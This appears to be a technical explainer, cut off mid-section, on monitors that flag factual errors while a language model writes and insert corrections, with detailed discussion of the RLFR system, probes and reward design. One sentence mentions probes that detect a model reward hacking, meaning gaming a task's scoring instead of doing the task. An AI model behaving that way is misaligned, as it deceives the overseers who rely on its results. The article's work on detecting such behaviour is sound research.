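# Monitors that edit a language model's output during generation, and how the edits change what follows

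## What an inline monitor does to a text that is still being written

An inline monitor is a detector that runs while a language model writes an answer. When it flags a passage as wrong or risky, it inserts an edit (a correction, a retraction or a warning) into the text before the model continues. Researchers have built such monitors to catch invented facts in encyclopedic prose, mistakes in algebra and breaches of company rules by customer-service agents. The language model that writes the answer is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next word.

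An edit changes the passage it addresses, as intended. It also changes what the policy writes afterwards because of how language models produce text.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. In symbols, it draws token $x_t$ from $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. The input at each step, called the context, is a single sequence that includes both the user's question and the model's unfinished answer.

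An ordinary language model does not revise text it has already written. *Answering While You Type* (2026), a study of systems that draft a reply before the user has finished typing, explains that changing one token in the middle invalidates the probabilities computed for all the later ones, so the model has to write the rest again. Diffusion language models, a less common kind, can revise earlier text.

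Suppose a model has written a prefix $a$ of its answer to a question $q$ when a monitor interrupts with an edit $e$. The model then draws its continuation from $p(\cdot \mid q, a, e)$ instead of $p(\cdot \mid q, a)$. The weights, the numbers set during training, are the same in both cases, and only the input differs. A change in behaviour that comes from the context rather than from new weights is called in-context learning. For example, given the list "sea, mer; bread, pain; dog," a model will usually write "chien" without being told to translate. A correction early in an answer can work similarly, by supplying the right fact and by giving the model an example of an answer that contains corrections.

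A model may not treat inserted words the same way as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how widely chat models spread their next-token probabilities while reading various texts, and found that the models were more certain after text they had written themselves than after another model's text. The gap was close to zero at 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of uncertainty) at about 70 billion. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models sometimes notice text that someone else has placed in their turn, or gradually move away from it. Most measurements of inline edits come from models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, so the results may differ for much larger ones.

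### One answer, with and without a correction

Suppose a user asks for a short history of a lighthouse. The lighthouse and both answers are invented. The correct history is that the town built the lighthouse in 1923, its first lamp was electric, and Edwin Carrow designed it.

| | False claim left in | Correction inserted after sentence 2 | Could the edit change this sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Marrow Point lighthouse stands at the harbour mouth. | The Marrow Point lighthouse stands at the harbour mouth. | No. The model had already written it. |
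| 2 | The town built it in 1887. | The town built it in 1887. *Correction: the town built it in 1923.* | This is the passage under edit. |
| 3 | Its first lamp burned oil. | Its first lamp was electric. | Yes. The kind of lamp depends on the date. |
| 4 | The tower turned 100 in 1987. | The tower turned 50 in 1973. | Yes. The anniversary follows from the date. |
| 5 | The lantern room is red. | The lantern room is red. | Yes, though here it did not. |
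| 6 | Edwin Carrow designed it. | It is unclear who designed it. | Yes. The answer has become more cautious. |

The first answer contains three false claims, in sentences 2, 3 and 4. In the second answer, the edit corrected one of them, and the other two never appeared. The second answer also lost a true fact from sentence 6, and a count of errors would not show this loss. Sentence 5 does not logically depend on the date, but the model still drew it from a different distribution, and another draw might have come out differently.

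Because of the same dependence, a monitor's mistake also affects later sentences. If 1887 had been right, the monitor's false alarm would have put a wrong date into the text, and sentences 3 and 4 would then have relied on it.

### The first system, and the numbers for judging one

The design goes back to *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 wrote short articles on 150 topics and a system checked each sentence before the next one began. The model first listed the key concepts in its sentence, such as a name, a date or a place. The system measured confidence in each concept by the lowest probability among its tokens. An average would hide low confidence in the first token of a name, because the model is often confident about the rest. For each low-confidence concept, the model wrote a yes/no question and answered it from text found by a web search.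 If the sentence failed the check, the model rewrote it from the search results, and the system added the corrected sentence to the prompt before generation continued. In the paper's worked example, the first sentence of an article on the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler gives his birthplace as Jupiter, Florida, and the system changes this to Austin, Texas before the model writes the second sentence.

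The reason for intervening so early was a pattern in GPT-3.5's unaided articles. A sentence was more often false when an earlier sentence in the same article was false, and this difference grew from the second sentence to the fifth. This suggests that early errors cause later ones, but an obscure topic could also produce errors throughout an article without one causing another.

Three numbers describe how well a monitor detects errors. The base rate is the share of passages that are wrong before the monitor judges them. In this experiment's hand-labelled articles, 47.5 of every 100 sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote unaided contained a hallucination, meaning a claim that the available evidence did not support. Recall is the share of real errors that the monitor flags. The web-search check caught 86% of the false sentences, or about 41 of the 47.5. Precision is the share of flags that are right.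 The check also flagged about 25 of the 52.5 true sentences, so 41 of its 66 flags were correct, a precision of 62%.

These many false alarms did little damage because the repair step turned only 3% of the wrongly flagged sentences into false ones, while it fixed 57.6% of the correctly flagged ones. A monitor that inserted "the previous sentence is wrong" at every flag would have added a false statement to the text with each false alarm.

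Searching the web after every sentence is slow, and many later monitors use a probe instead. A probe is a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token, and outputs a probability. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained the simplest kind of probe, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations for one token, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe scores each name or date as it appears, with almost no extra computation. On Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than this research usually uses, a hallucinated entity scored higher than a supported one 87% of the time.

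A monitor flags a claim only when the probability it assigns passes a threshold. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold at 0.7 in RLFR, a system from the company Goodfire. With Gemma-3-12B as the starting point for the policy, this gave a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

### Stopping, rewriting afterwards and steering

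The bluntest alternative to inserting text after a flag is to stop the response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that monitor Claude's output as it streams and end the response when they detect a breach of policy, which leaves no later text in that answer for an edit to influence. Before the next request, developers must remove or rephrase the turn that set off the refusal, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals continue. Obeso and colleagues also tried a gentler form of stopping, in which the system abstains from answering when the probe signals a high risk of hallucination.

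A second option is to let the model finish and then revise. *FastDC* (2026) speeds up a pipeline that scores the completed answer, returns it at once if uncertainty is low, and otherwise gathers evidence and revises the answer against each item in turn. Varshney and colleagues object that a late repair cannot guide sentences the model has already built on the error. A thorough reviser can still fix those sentences one by one, and the best direct comparison gives the objection little support. In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) used the same checker (a fine-tuned Mistral 7B) and the same reviser (GPT-4o) in two ways, sentence by sentence and once at the end. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, both ways raised Mistral 7B's score from 26.4 to 32.3 when it answered from memory. The advantage of working sentence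 by sentence was efficiency, with about 69 newly written tokens per answer instead of 114. But Ko and colleagues did not run the checker and reviser alongside the answering model, so their result is less relevant to how a model continues from repaired text.

In the same experiment, when GPT-4o wrote the original answers from memory, its score fell from 35.7 to about 32 under either procedure. Checking and revision can therefore make a strong model's answers worse, even if they improve a weaker model's.

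The third alternative alters the policy's activations and inserts no text. *FactCheckmate* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to predict a hallucination from the activations over the question alone, and a second small network to adjust those activations before the first word of the answer. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduces "dynamic intervention", which adds a corrective vector only in those parts of the network where a detector signals a hallucination. *LLM-CAS* (2025) trains an agent to pick a temporary change to selected neurons for each input. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) separates detection from remedy and responds to a flag by searching among candidate next words instead of adding a vector. These methods may change every later word, but they leave no correction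 in the text for a user to check or for the policy to read.

### Shorter edits, and more left to the policy

Checks now require less computation than in 2023, and some edits only add a comment to the text. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) translates written rules into code, runs the code against a model's reasoning as the model generates it, and inserts feedback when a step breaks a rule. With this feedback, Qwen3-30B completed 87% of the telecom tasks in a test of customer-service agents, up from 32%.

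*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a monitor that picks equations out of a model's working and uses ordinary algebra software to compare the two sides numerically, which takes about 25 milliseconds. When the sides disagree, the system keeps the faulty line, discards everything the model wrote after it and appends a remark that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct". The remark gives the two conflicting values and leaves the model to find the mistake. On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for a model with 30 billion parameters, from 45.2% to 48.2% for one with 12 billion and from 23.4% to 24.8% for one with 4 billion. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on the answers the monitor flagged and hardly changed on the rest. The smallest model gained least, partly because the monitor flagged only about a fifth of its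 answers.

An inline monitor has to write inside the policy's unfinished answer, which not every provider allows. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended that developers supply the opening words of a reply for Claude to continue. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for agent-building software, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support this. For some accounts and models, Anthropic also returns an error if a developer alters messages that precede a block of the model's reasoning. An outside developer who wants a true inline monitor therefore needs a model with open weights or a provider that still accepts a partly written answer.

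The remark in the algebra system corrects nothing by itself, so the whole gain had to come from what the model wrote next. The source of the gain is less clear in the 2023 system, which cut the share of false sentences from 47.5% to 14.5%. Its repairs alone do not seem to account for that drop. If, in every 100 sentences, the check catches 41 false ones and the repair step fixes 57.6% of those, about 24 false sentences remain, plus perhaps one created by a false alarm. That is about ten more than the 14.5 that Varshney and colleagues counted. The difference may be errors that never arose because the model was continuing from repaired text. It may also reflect differences between the separate tests that produced these figures, so the figures cannot settle the matter. Anyone who builds an inline monitor, or reads a claim about one, faces the same problem of working out how much of a fall in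 errors comes from the edits and how much from the model writing differently after them.

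## Building the loop that detects, corrects and resumes

Goodfire's RLFR system can run the same monitor in two ways. In an inline run, the system inserts each edit and the policy continues from the edited text. In a silent run, the system records the flags and edits but keeps them out of the policy's context. Comparing the two runs shows how much the edits change the later text. Prasad and colleagues published the loop step by step, with its prompts and training settings, so others can follow it to build a similar monitor.

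### From a flag to an edit

Two probes look for errors. The localization probe reads the activations at each token and predicts whether the token belongs to the same claim as the previous token. This divides the text into claims, which are single checkable statements such as a date or the title of a paper. The classification probe then reads the activations across each claim and outputs the probability that it is false. Prasad and colleagues found that they needed both steps for reliable detection.

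When the probability exceeds 0.7, the system asks the policy for an edit. It does this in a separate context, so the request never appears in the answer. There the policy reads that a "student" wrote the text and that a grader flagged one claim as possibly false. It reasons about the claim without access to the web and picks one of three actions:

- **Maintain** the claim, if it is certain that the claim is true.
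- **Correct** the claim, if it knows that the claim is wrong and knows the right answer.
- **Retract** the claim, if it is unsure.

The policy also writes a short remark that continues the student's text, often beginning "...actually, let me check that." Only this remark goes into the answer. If the policy maintains the claim, the system inserts nothing.

The full loop has ten steps:

1. The policy writes a draft of the answer, up to a set length.
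2. The system sets its scanning position to the first token of the draft.
3. From that position onwards, the localization probe marks out the claims.
4. The classification probe scores each claim. If no score exceeds the threshold, the system returns the answer and stops.
5. Otherwise, the system selects the earliest claim above the threshold.
6. The policy writes an edit for that claim in a separate context.
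7. In an inline run, the system inserts the edit straight after the claim. In a silent run, it saves the edit elsewhere. In both cases, it adds one to its count of edits.
8. In an inline run, the scanning position moves to the end of the edit, and the policy writes a new continuation from there. In a silent run, the position moves to the end of the claim, and the policy writes nothing new.
9. If the answer has reached its maximum length, the system stops.
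10. Otherwise, it returns to step 3, and continues until no claim exceeds the threshold, the answer is too long or the count reaches 30 edits.

Because the policy starts with a whole draft, an inline run discards everything after the flagged claim and regenerates it. A live product could avoid this waste by scanning the text as it streams. It would have to wait for one token after each claim, because the localization probe can't detect that a claim has ended until then.

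An edit can arrive in the middle of a sentence. In one answer, the policy wrote that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, and the edit corrected the number to 7. In another, the policy wrote that the European Commission blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. It then retracted the claim, saying it was not aware of such a decision that year, but did not give the correct date, 2019.

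Inline runs of the trained policy averaged about six edits per answer, far below the limit of 30. The probes skip the edits and resume scanning after them, so the loop cannot detect a new false claim within an edit.

### What the probes learned from

The prompts come from LongFact++, a dataset that Obeso and colleagues made by expanding an earlier collection of 2,280 factual questions to about ten times its size. Prasad and colleagues used about 20,000 of these prompts for training and another 999 for the final test. The test prompts cover biography, medicine, law and citations, but not the science, history and geography that also appear in the training set.

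The training data came from Gemma-3-12B-IT, which answered each prompt four times. Each prompt also asked for as many specific details as possible, so the model included names and dates it might otherwise have left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed the claims in each answer and checked every claim twice with web search, and a label counted only if both checks agreed. An average answer contained about 65 claims, of which Gemini found 42 supported and 15 unsupported and could not settle the rest. Ordinary questions are less likely to make a model guess, so a monitor in everyday use may encounter fewer errors.

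Probes are usually evaluated by AUC, the chance that a random false claim scores higher than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On validation data, the classification probe reached 0.94 and the localization probe reached 0.88. Validation was easier than real use because Gemini had already marked out the claims for the classification probe, and the activations came from the original model. In the working loop, the classification probe scores whatever spans the localization probe finds, using activations from a policy that training has changed.

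Gemini also graded the final test, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If it made the same mistakes both times, the system would look more accurate than it is. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no rate of agreement. Obeso and colleagues built a similar pipeline using Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, and a human checker agreed with its labels on 84% of 50 samples. When they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the pipeline found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as false.

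### Detecting errors token by token

The linear probe of Obeso and colleagues scores single tokens and does not first divide the text into claims. The difficulty is that labels apply to whole phrases, although the error may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. They therefore trained the probe to minimise

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\Big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big)$$

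Here $p_i$ is the probe's probability for token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the token is part of a hallucinated phrase and 0 if not. $y_s$ is the label of the whole phrase $s$. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside labelled phrases and 1 elsewhere. The first sum treats every token separately. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each phrase, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag "born in 2002", but every token in a true phrase must score low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, shifting the emphasis from the first sum to the second.

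A probe of this kind can flag a claim before it is complete, whereas RLFR evaluates the whole claim after it ends. This delay matters little for an inline monitor, because a claim has to be finished before an edit can correct it.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe caught 65% of hallucinated entities when it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Adding LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights, raised this to 72%. Unlike the linear probe, which leaves the policy unchanged, adapters inside the policy also change what it writes. Some lightly restrained versions seemed to make the model more cautious even without any edits, and anyone measuring a monitor's effect could mistake that caution for a result of its corrections. A penalty for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities largely prevented the change while reducing detection only slightly.

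Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. A probe trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC on text from other models. So a builder who cannot read the policy's activations could pass its text through a second, open model and monitor that model's activations, though this takes more compute.

Obeso and colleagues' results with an abstaining system are a good argument for editing instead. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Halting at high-scoring tokens improved the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. In a long answer with dozens of claims, halting at the first flag would waste even more.

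Interest in activation-based monitors has since spread beyond factual errors. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers expect problems to become harder to catch by reading a model's output and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. This makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. However, many monitoring techniques are new and researchers poorly understand their limits, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). Evidence on what to do after a monitor flags a problem still comes mostly from much smaller models.

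### Training the policy to write edits

Gemma-3-12B was bad at writing edits before training. Given 1.14 million of its own false claims, it kept 39% of them. Only 15% of its corrections fixed the error without introducing another. Its retractions were better, with 69% withdrawing the right thing.

Prasad and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the edits. In each round, the model being trained wrote answers, the monitor flagged claims in them, and the model wrote 32 candidate edits for each flagged claim. Training then made edits that scored above the average for the same claim more likely.

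Two more probes supplied most of the score, one for corrections and one for retractions. Each was trained on Gemini's grades to predict whether an edit resolved the error, and each reached an AUC of 0.88. A frozen copy of the original Gemma also judged the wording. Unreadable or badly formatted edits scored −0.2. Edits scored 0 if they were vague, mentioned "the student" or did not carry out the action the policy had picked. Any other correction scored the probe's probability that it was right, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, or between 0.1 and 0.65 if the correction was not specific enough.

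Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so they needed a handicap. A retraction to which the probe gave probability $p$ earned

$$R = 0.65 \times \mathrm{clip}(p - \lambda,\ 0.1,\ 0.95)$$

where "clip" keeps the value between the two limits. The handicap $\lambda$ started at zero, and after each round it changed by $0.2(\hat{r} - 0.4)$, where $\hat{r}$ was the share of retractions among the usable edits. It therefore rose whenever retractions made up more than 40%. The need for this shows in the results. After 60 steps of training, the policy's edits correctly retracted half of the real errors that the monitor caught, but fixed fewer than 3%. By step 360 they retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

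The scheme did not reward the policy for maintaining a claim, even when the flag was a false alarm. Before training, the policy maintained 38% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged in inline runs, so it acted as a second check on the monitor. After training, it maintained about one in a thousand, so nearly every false alarm puts an unjustified correction or retraction into the text. For example, in an answer about contract law, the policy described a sculptor called Moreau who refuses to finish a statue, apparently as an invented illustration. The monitor flagged this, and the edit inserted an objection that no such sculptor was known. To keep the second check, a builder would have to include false alarms in training and reward the policy for maintaining the claims that were wrongly flagged.

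The reward probes read the activations of the frozen copy as it processed each edit, not those of the policy being trained. Otherwise, training might have changed the policy's activations in ways that raised the probes' scores without improving its edits. Prasad and colleagues argue that with a frozen copy, the policy can raise its score only by writing different text. It could in principle learn wording that the probes score too highly, but Gemini's separate grades also rose during training, so the edits do seem to have improved. After training, the probes selected edits equally well using the trained policy's own activations, so a deployed system needs only one copy of the model.

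Probes also made the training affordable. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800 over the first 300 steps. If Gemini had graded every edit instead, the web searches alone would have cost about $344,000. Alternatives that looked cheaper worked badly. Fine-tuning Gemma directly on labelled corrections raised the share of errors fixed by only 2 to 4 points. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's own written ratings as the reward, and the policy began to hallucinate more.

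All of this training took place in the separate context. It trained the policy to write edits, but not to continue an answer that already contained them. If the policy becomes more careful after an edit in an inline run, it did not learn to do so from examples of edited answers. Each edit also takes the policy a little further from the kind of text it was trained on. Prasad and colleagues suggest training on edited answers in future, which could make the loop more stable but would also make it harder to tell whether an effect came from the context or from training.

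### Correct, replace or warn

RLFR leaves the false claim in the text and adds the correction after it. One passage in the paper describes edits as replacing the original words, but the published procedure and examples all keep those words. Adding a correction suits a live answer because the user may already have read the mistake. It also lets the user see what the monitor did and disagree with it. However, the corrections make the answer longer and repeatedly interrupt it.

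Replacing the faulty text makes the answer cleaner and removes words the policy might otherwise build on. But a false alarm then deletes a true claim and leaves no sign of the deletion in the text. The text also no longer shows mistakes being caught, and that example may be part of what makes the policy more careful.

An alert containing only a request for the policy to check its work is the shortest edit and cannot introduce a wrong fact. It works only if the policy can find and fix the error.

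Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, compared an alert with a replacement on arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They planted a wrong result in an earlier step, and a linear probe watched for signs of it. When the probe fired, the system did one of three things:

- **Reprompt:** it added a fixed instruction to recheck before the model continued.
- **Replace-prior:** it had the model write the previous step again, and put the new version in place of the old one.
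- **Branch-and-pick:** it sampled several versions of the next step and kept the one that looked least like an error to the probe.

The probe detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98 on all the models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. On 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B, reprompting changed nothing, as it neither rescued a wrong final answer nor spoiled a right one. Replacing the earlier step rescued 21 answers and spoiled 16. Branch-and-pick rescued 4 and spoiled 1, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rescued 4 and spoiled none. (The paper's abstract describes reprompting as spoiling about as many answers as it rescues, which contradicts its own detailed results.)

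A net gain of five answers out of 65 could easily be chance, and the results varied widely by type of error. Replacement rescued 7 answers and spoiled 1 when the planted error was a wrong unit, but rescued 2 and spoiled 4 when it was a percentage taken the wrong way round. There was also little to gain, because these models got only 23 to 31% of the problems right without any planted error, and the errors lowered that by 4 to 8 points. A model this weak often makes a new mistake when it redoes a step, and it may have been about to reach the right answer despite the old one. Goel and colleagues also found that the probe could not predict which planted errors would spoil the final answer, so a monitor can correctly detect an error and still gain nothing by interrupting.

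Alerts can help even though reprompting failed. The arithmetic experiment used the same instruction every time, whereas the algebra monitor of Elimelech and colleagues identifies the specific fault. Its alerts helped, especially with the largest policy. This suggests that alerts should be specific and used only with models that can act on them.

### Who writes the edit, and how many times

RLFR's policy writes its own edits, so the loop needs no second language model and the edits match the answer's style. But the policy corrects errors using the same memory that produced them. A stronger model can supply facts that the policy lacks, although running it takes more compute and time. Those facts also complicate any later measurement, because they can improve the following sentences in a way that the policy's own edits could not.

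Inserting a fixed template takes the least compute and adds no invented claims. Its wording should remain true even when the monitor is wrong, so "I have not verified that date" is better than "that date is wrong".

If the policy writes the edits, a builder can ask for one or choose the best of several. For best-of-N, RLFR samples N edits, takes a vote on the action, and keeps the edit with the winning action that scores highest on the relevant reward probe. The table gives results from silent runs as shares of the real errors that the monitor caught, averaged over three runs each.

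| Policy and number of edits sampled | Error fixed | Error correctly retracted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3-12B, 1 edit | 4% | 13% | 83% |
| Original Gemma-3-12B, best of 32 | 11% | 19% | 69% |
| Trained policy, 1 edit | 17% | 36% | 48% |
| Trained policy, best of 32 | 23% | 32% | 45% |

Sampling 32 edits raised the original model's total from 17% to 31%. The trained policy's total rose by only 3 points, though more of its edits became full corrections. Training thus achieved more than extra sampling, and it doesn't add computation to every flag. Best-of-N is a reasonable substitute for a team that cannot train its policy but has a good way to choose among the candidates. When Gemma rated the 32 candidates itself in writing, the total reached only 22%.

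Even the best arrangement in the table leaves 45% of the caught errors without a proper repair. Some of the failed edits deny things that are real. In one, the policy invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court tax case, then retracted them by suggesting that the case did not exist.

### Two faults and their cures

In early versions of RLFR, the policy sometimes responded to an edit as if someone else had written it, remarking on the interruption and addressing a "you" who had stepped in to correct it. This happened more often when the researchers wrote test edits by hand, and it no longer occurred in the final system. Prasad and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but it probably helps that the policy writes the edits itself and that training gives no reward to edits that mention the student or the grader. Builders who use a template or a stronger model have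 more reason to check for this fault, since their edits will differ more from the policy's own style.

The other early fault was a rare loop in which the monitor fired again as soon as the policy resumed after an edit, producing edit after edit until the answer was useless. Adding newlines after each inserted edit stopped this. The reason is unclear, but a line break may keep the probes from treating the policy's next words as part of the disputed claim. The limit of 30 edits would not have been enough by itself, because a loop can ruin an answer well before the thirtieth edit. A builder could also stop inserting edits when several arrive in a row with almost no new text between them.

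## Why the text after a correction changes

An edit changes the input to every later step, so the later text is bound to change, but it is less obvious why it should become more accurate. When Prasad and colleagues used the original Gemma-3-12B as the policy, its answers contained an average of 17.5 false claims in silent runs and 13.0 in inline runs. Both counts include false claims that an edit later fixed or retracted, so the 26% fall came from the policy making fewer false claims once its context contained edits, not from the repairs themselves.

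A correction may change the text that follows for at least four reasons. It may remove a false premise, so claims that would have relied on it never appear. It may be evidence that the answer is carefully written, which makes accurate sentences more likely to follow. The policy may imitate the edit by making corrections of its own. Or the edit may interrupt a run of errors that the policy would otherwise have continued.

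| Explanation | What should improve | What a false alarm should do |
|---|---|---|
| A false premise is gone | Only claims that depend on the corrected one | Spoil the claims that depend on it |
| The edit is evidence of careful writing | Claims on any subject | Make the later text more careful all the same |
| The policy copies self-correction | The share of errors that the policy corrects, not the number it makes | Lead the policy to "correct" true claims |
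| A run of errors is broken | Claims on any subject, most of all if the edit deletes the error | Little, since there was no error to remove |

Several of these causes may operate at once. Researchers could tell them apart by inserting edits of known accuracy on chosen subjects, but most of the evidence so far comes from studies of other problems.

### A false premise is gone

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed how one error can produce another. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not work out such answers in a single step, but their first token was "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. The explanation then had to fit that answer. For example, GPT-4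 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685.

The models often had the knowledge to avoid these false explanations. In a separate session, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false explanations as wrong, and ChatGPT identified 67%. Asking the models to think step by step made wrong answers much rarer, but an early error in the reasoning could still lead to others. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations learned in training. A false premise makes the words that usually go with it more likely, much as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely.

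These experiments show that a false premise can cause further errors, at least when the question requires a justification for it. Zhang and colleagues did not have the model continue from a corrected first word, so they did not measure how many errors a correction would prevent.

Removing false premises probably explains some, but not all, of the improvement in RLFR. The original Gemma's edits fixed or properly retracted only 21% of the false claims that the monitor caught in inline runs, or about 1.7 claims per answer, while the number of false claims fell by about 4.5 per answer. To explain the whole drop, each successful edit would have had to prevent nearly three further errors, which is unlikely in answers that contain many separate names, dates and citations. An unsuccessful edit can also replace one false premise with another, such as one wrong date with a different wrong date, but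 later claims can then rely on the new one.

### The edit as evidence of careful writing

Prasad and colleagues suspect that the edits change the model's "beliefs" about the text it is writing. They cite *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), which describes in-context learning as a gradual weighing of evidence. The two papers share an author, Ekdeep Singh Lubana. A belief here is a probability inferred from the model's behaviour and need not involve conscious opinion.

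Applied to an inline monitor, the idea is that the training data contained both careful and careless writing. At each point the policy's next words depend on how strongly the context suggests one or the other. Let $c$ stand for "this is careful text", $c'$ for "this is not", and $x$ for the context. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

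The left side is the log-odds of careful text, which is zero when the two possibilities are equally likely. The first term on the right is the starting point, and the second is the evidence from the context. If each of $N$ examples supplied the same amount of evidence, the second term would grow in proportion to $N$. In language models it grows more slowly, so Bigelow and colleagues use a power of $N$:

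$$\text{log-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly additional examples lose their value. The last term covers activation steering, where $m$ is the size of a vector added to the model's activations and $a$ is its effect. For a monitor that only inserts text, $m = 0$. Log-odds of $L$ correspond to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

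In the following illustrative example, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, and 30% of claims are false in ordinary text and 15% in careful text. Nobody has measured these values for an inline monitor.

| Edits so far | Log-odds of careful text | Probability of careful text | Expected share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2% | 29.7% |
| 1 | −2.7 | 6% | 29.1% |
| 2 | −1.7 | 15% | 27.8% |
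| 3 | −0.9 | 30% | 25.6% |
| 4 | −0.1 | 49% | 22.7% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 67% | 19.9% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 81% | 17.8% |
| 8 | 2.9 | 95% | 15.8% |

The first edit raises the probability of careful text by less than 5 points, and the fourth raises it by 19. Yet the fourth edit supplies less evidence than the first, adding 0.8 to the log-odds instead of 1.3. The difference arises because a step in log-odds changes the probability very little near 0% or 100% and a great deal near 50%. The two possibilities become equally likely at

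$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

which is just over four edits in this example.

The slow start depends on where the policy begins. If it began at $b = -1$, the first edit would raise the probability from 27% to 57%, and each later edit would raise it by less. An experiment that found no sudden change would therefore not refute the theory.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on personas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered yes/no questions as a persona, such as a narcissist, and then measured the probability that its next answer would also fit the persona. As the number of exchanges increased, this probability rose slowly, then sharply, and then levelled off. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.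 The other models in the study were similar in size, with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

The persona results may not apply to corrected facts, because every example in those experiments pointed the same way. In RLFR, each edit comes with an error. The correction suggests careful writing while the error suggests careless writing, and the formula cannot predict which will have more influence. If the errors did, $\gamma$ would be negative and each edit would make the later text worse. The fit also describes averages over many contexts, so it may predict individual answers poorly.

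Still, this explanation has one clear advantage over the idea that the edit removes a false premise, because it can explain how a wrong edit could help. A failed correction can look as careful as a good one, and most of the original Gemma's edits were wrong.

### Clusters in the activations

Prasad and colleagues also looked for signs of such a shift inside the model. They took one answer from the trained policy and one from the original Gemma, each with two edits, and ran both through the original Gemma. They recorded the activations halfway through the network, kept the five main directions of variation, and arranged the tokens in a tree so that tokens with similar activations shared a branch.

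In the trained policy's answer, the tokens of each flagged claim and its edit formed neighbouring groups. When the analysis covered both edits together, those groups merged into one cluster. In the original model's answer, the corresponding tokens were scattered across the tree. Prasad and colleagues take the merged cluster as a sign that one edit primes the policy to be factual in the next.

This is very weak evidence. It compares a single answer from each model, and the answers differ in content as well as source. The trained policy's edits share stock openings, so similar wording alone could explain why they cluster together. Ruling this out would require inserting text with the same wording but no correction. The cluster also contains the edits, whereas errors decrease in the ordinary text between and after them.

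A more basic problem is that the original Gemma also made 26% fewer false claims in inline runs. If its scattered tree is typical, edits can reduce errors without producing such a cluster.

### Copying the act of self-correction

Language models readily continue patterns, so after three corrections in an answer, the policy might begin to add its own without the monitor's intervention.

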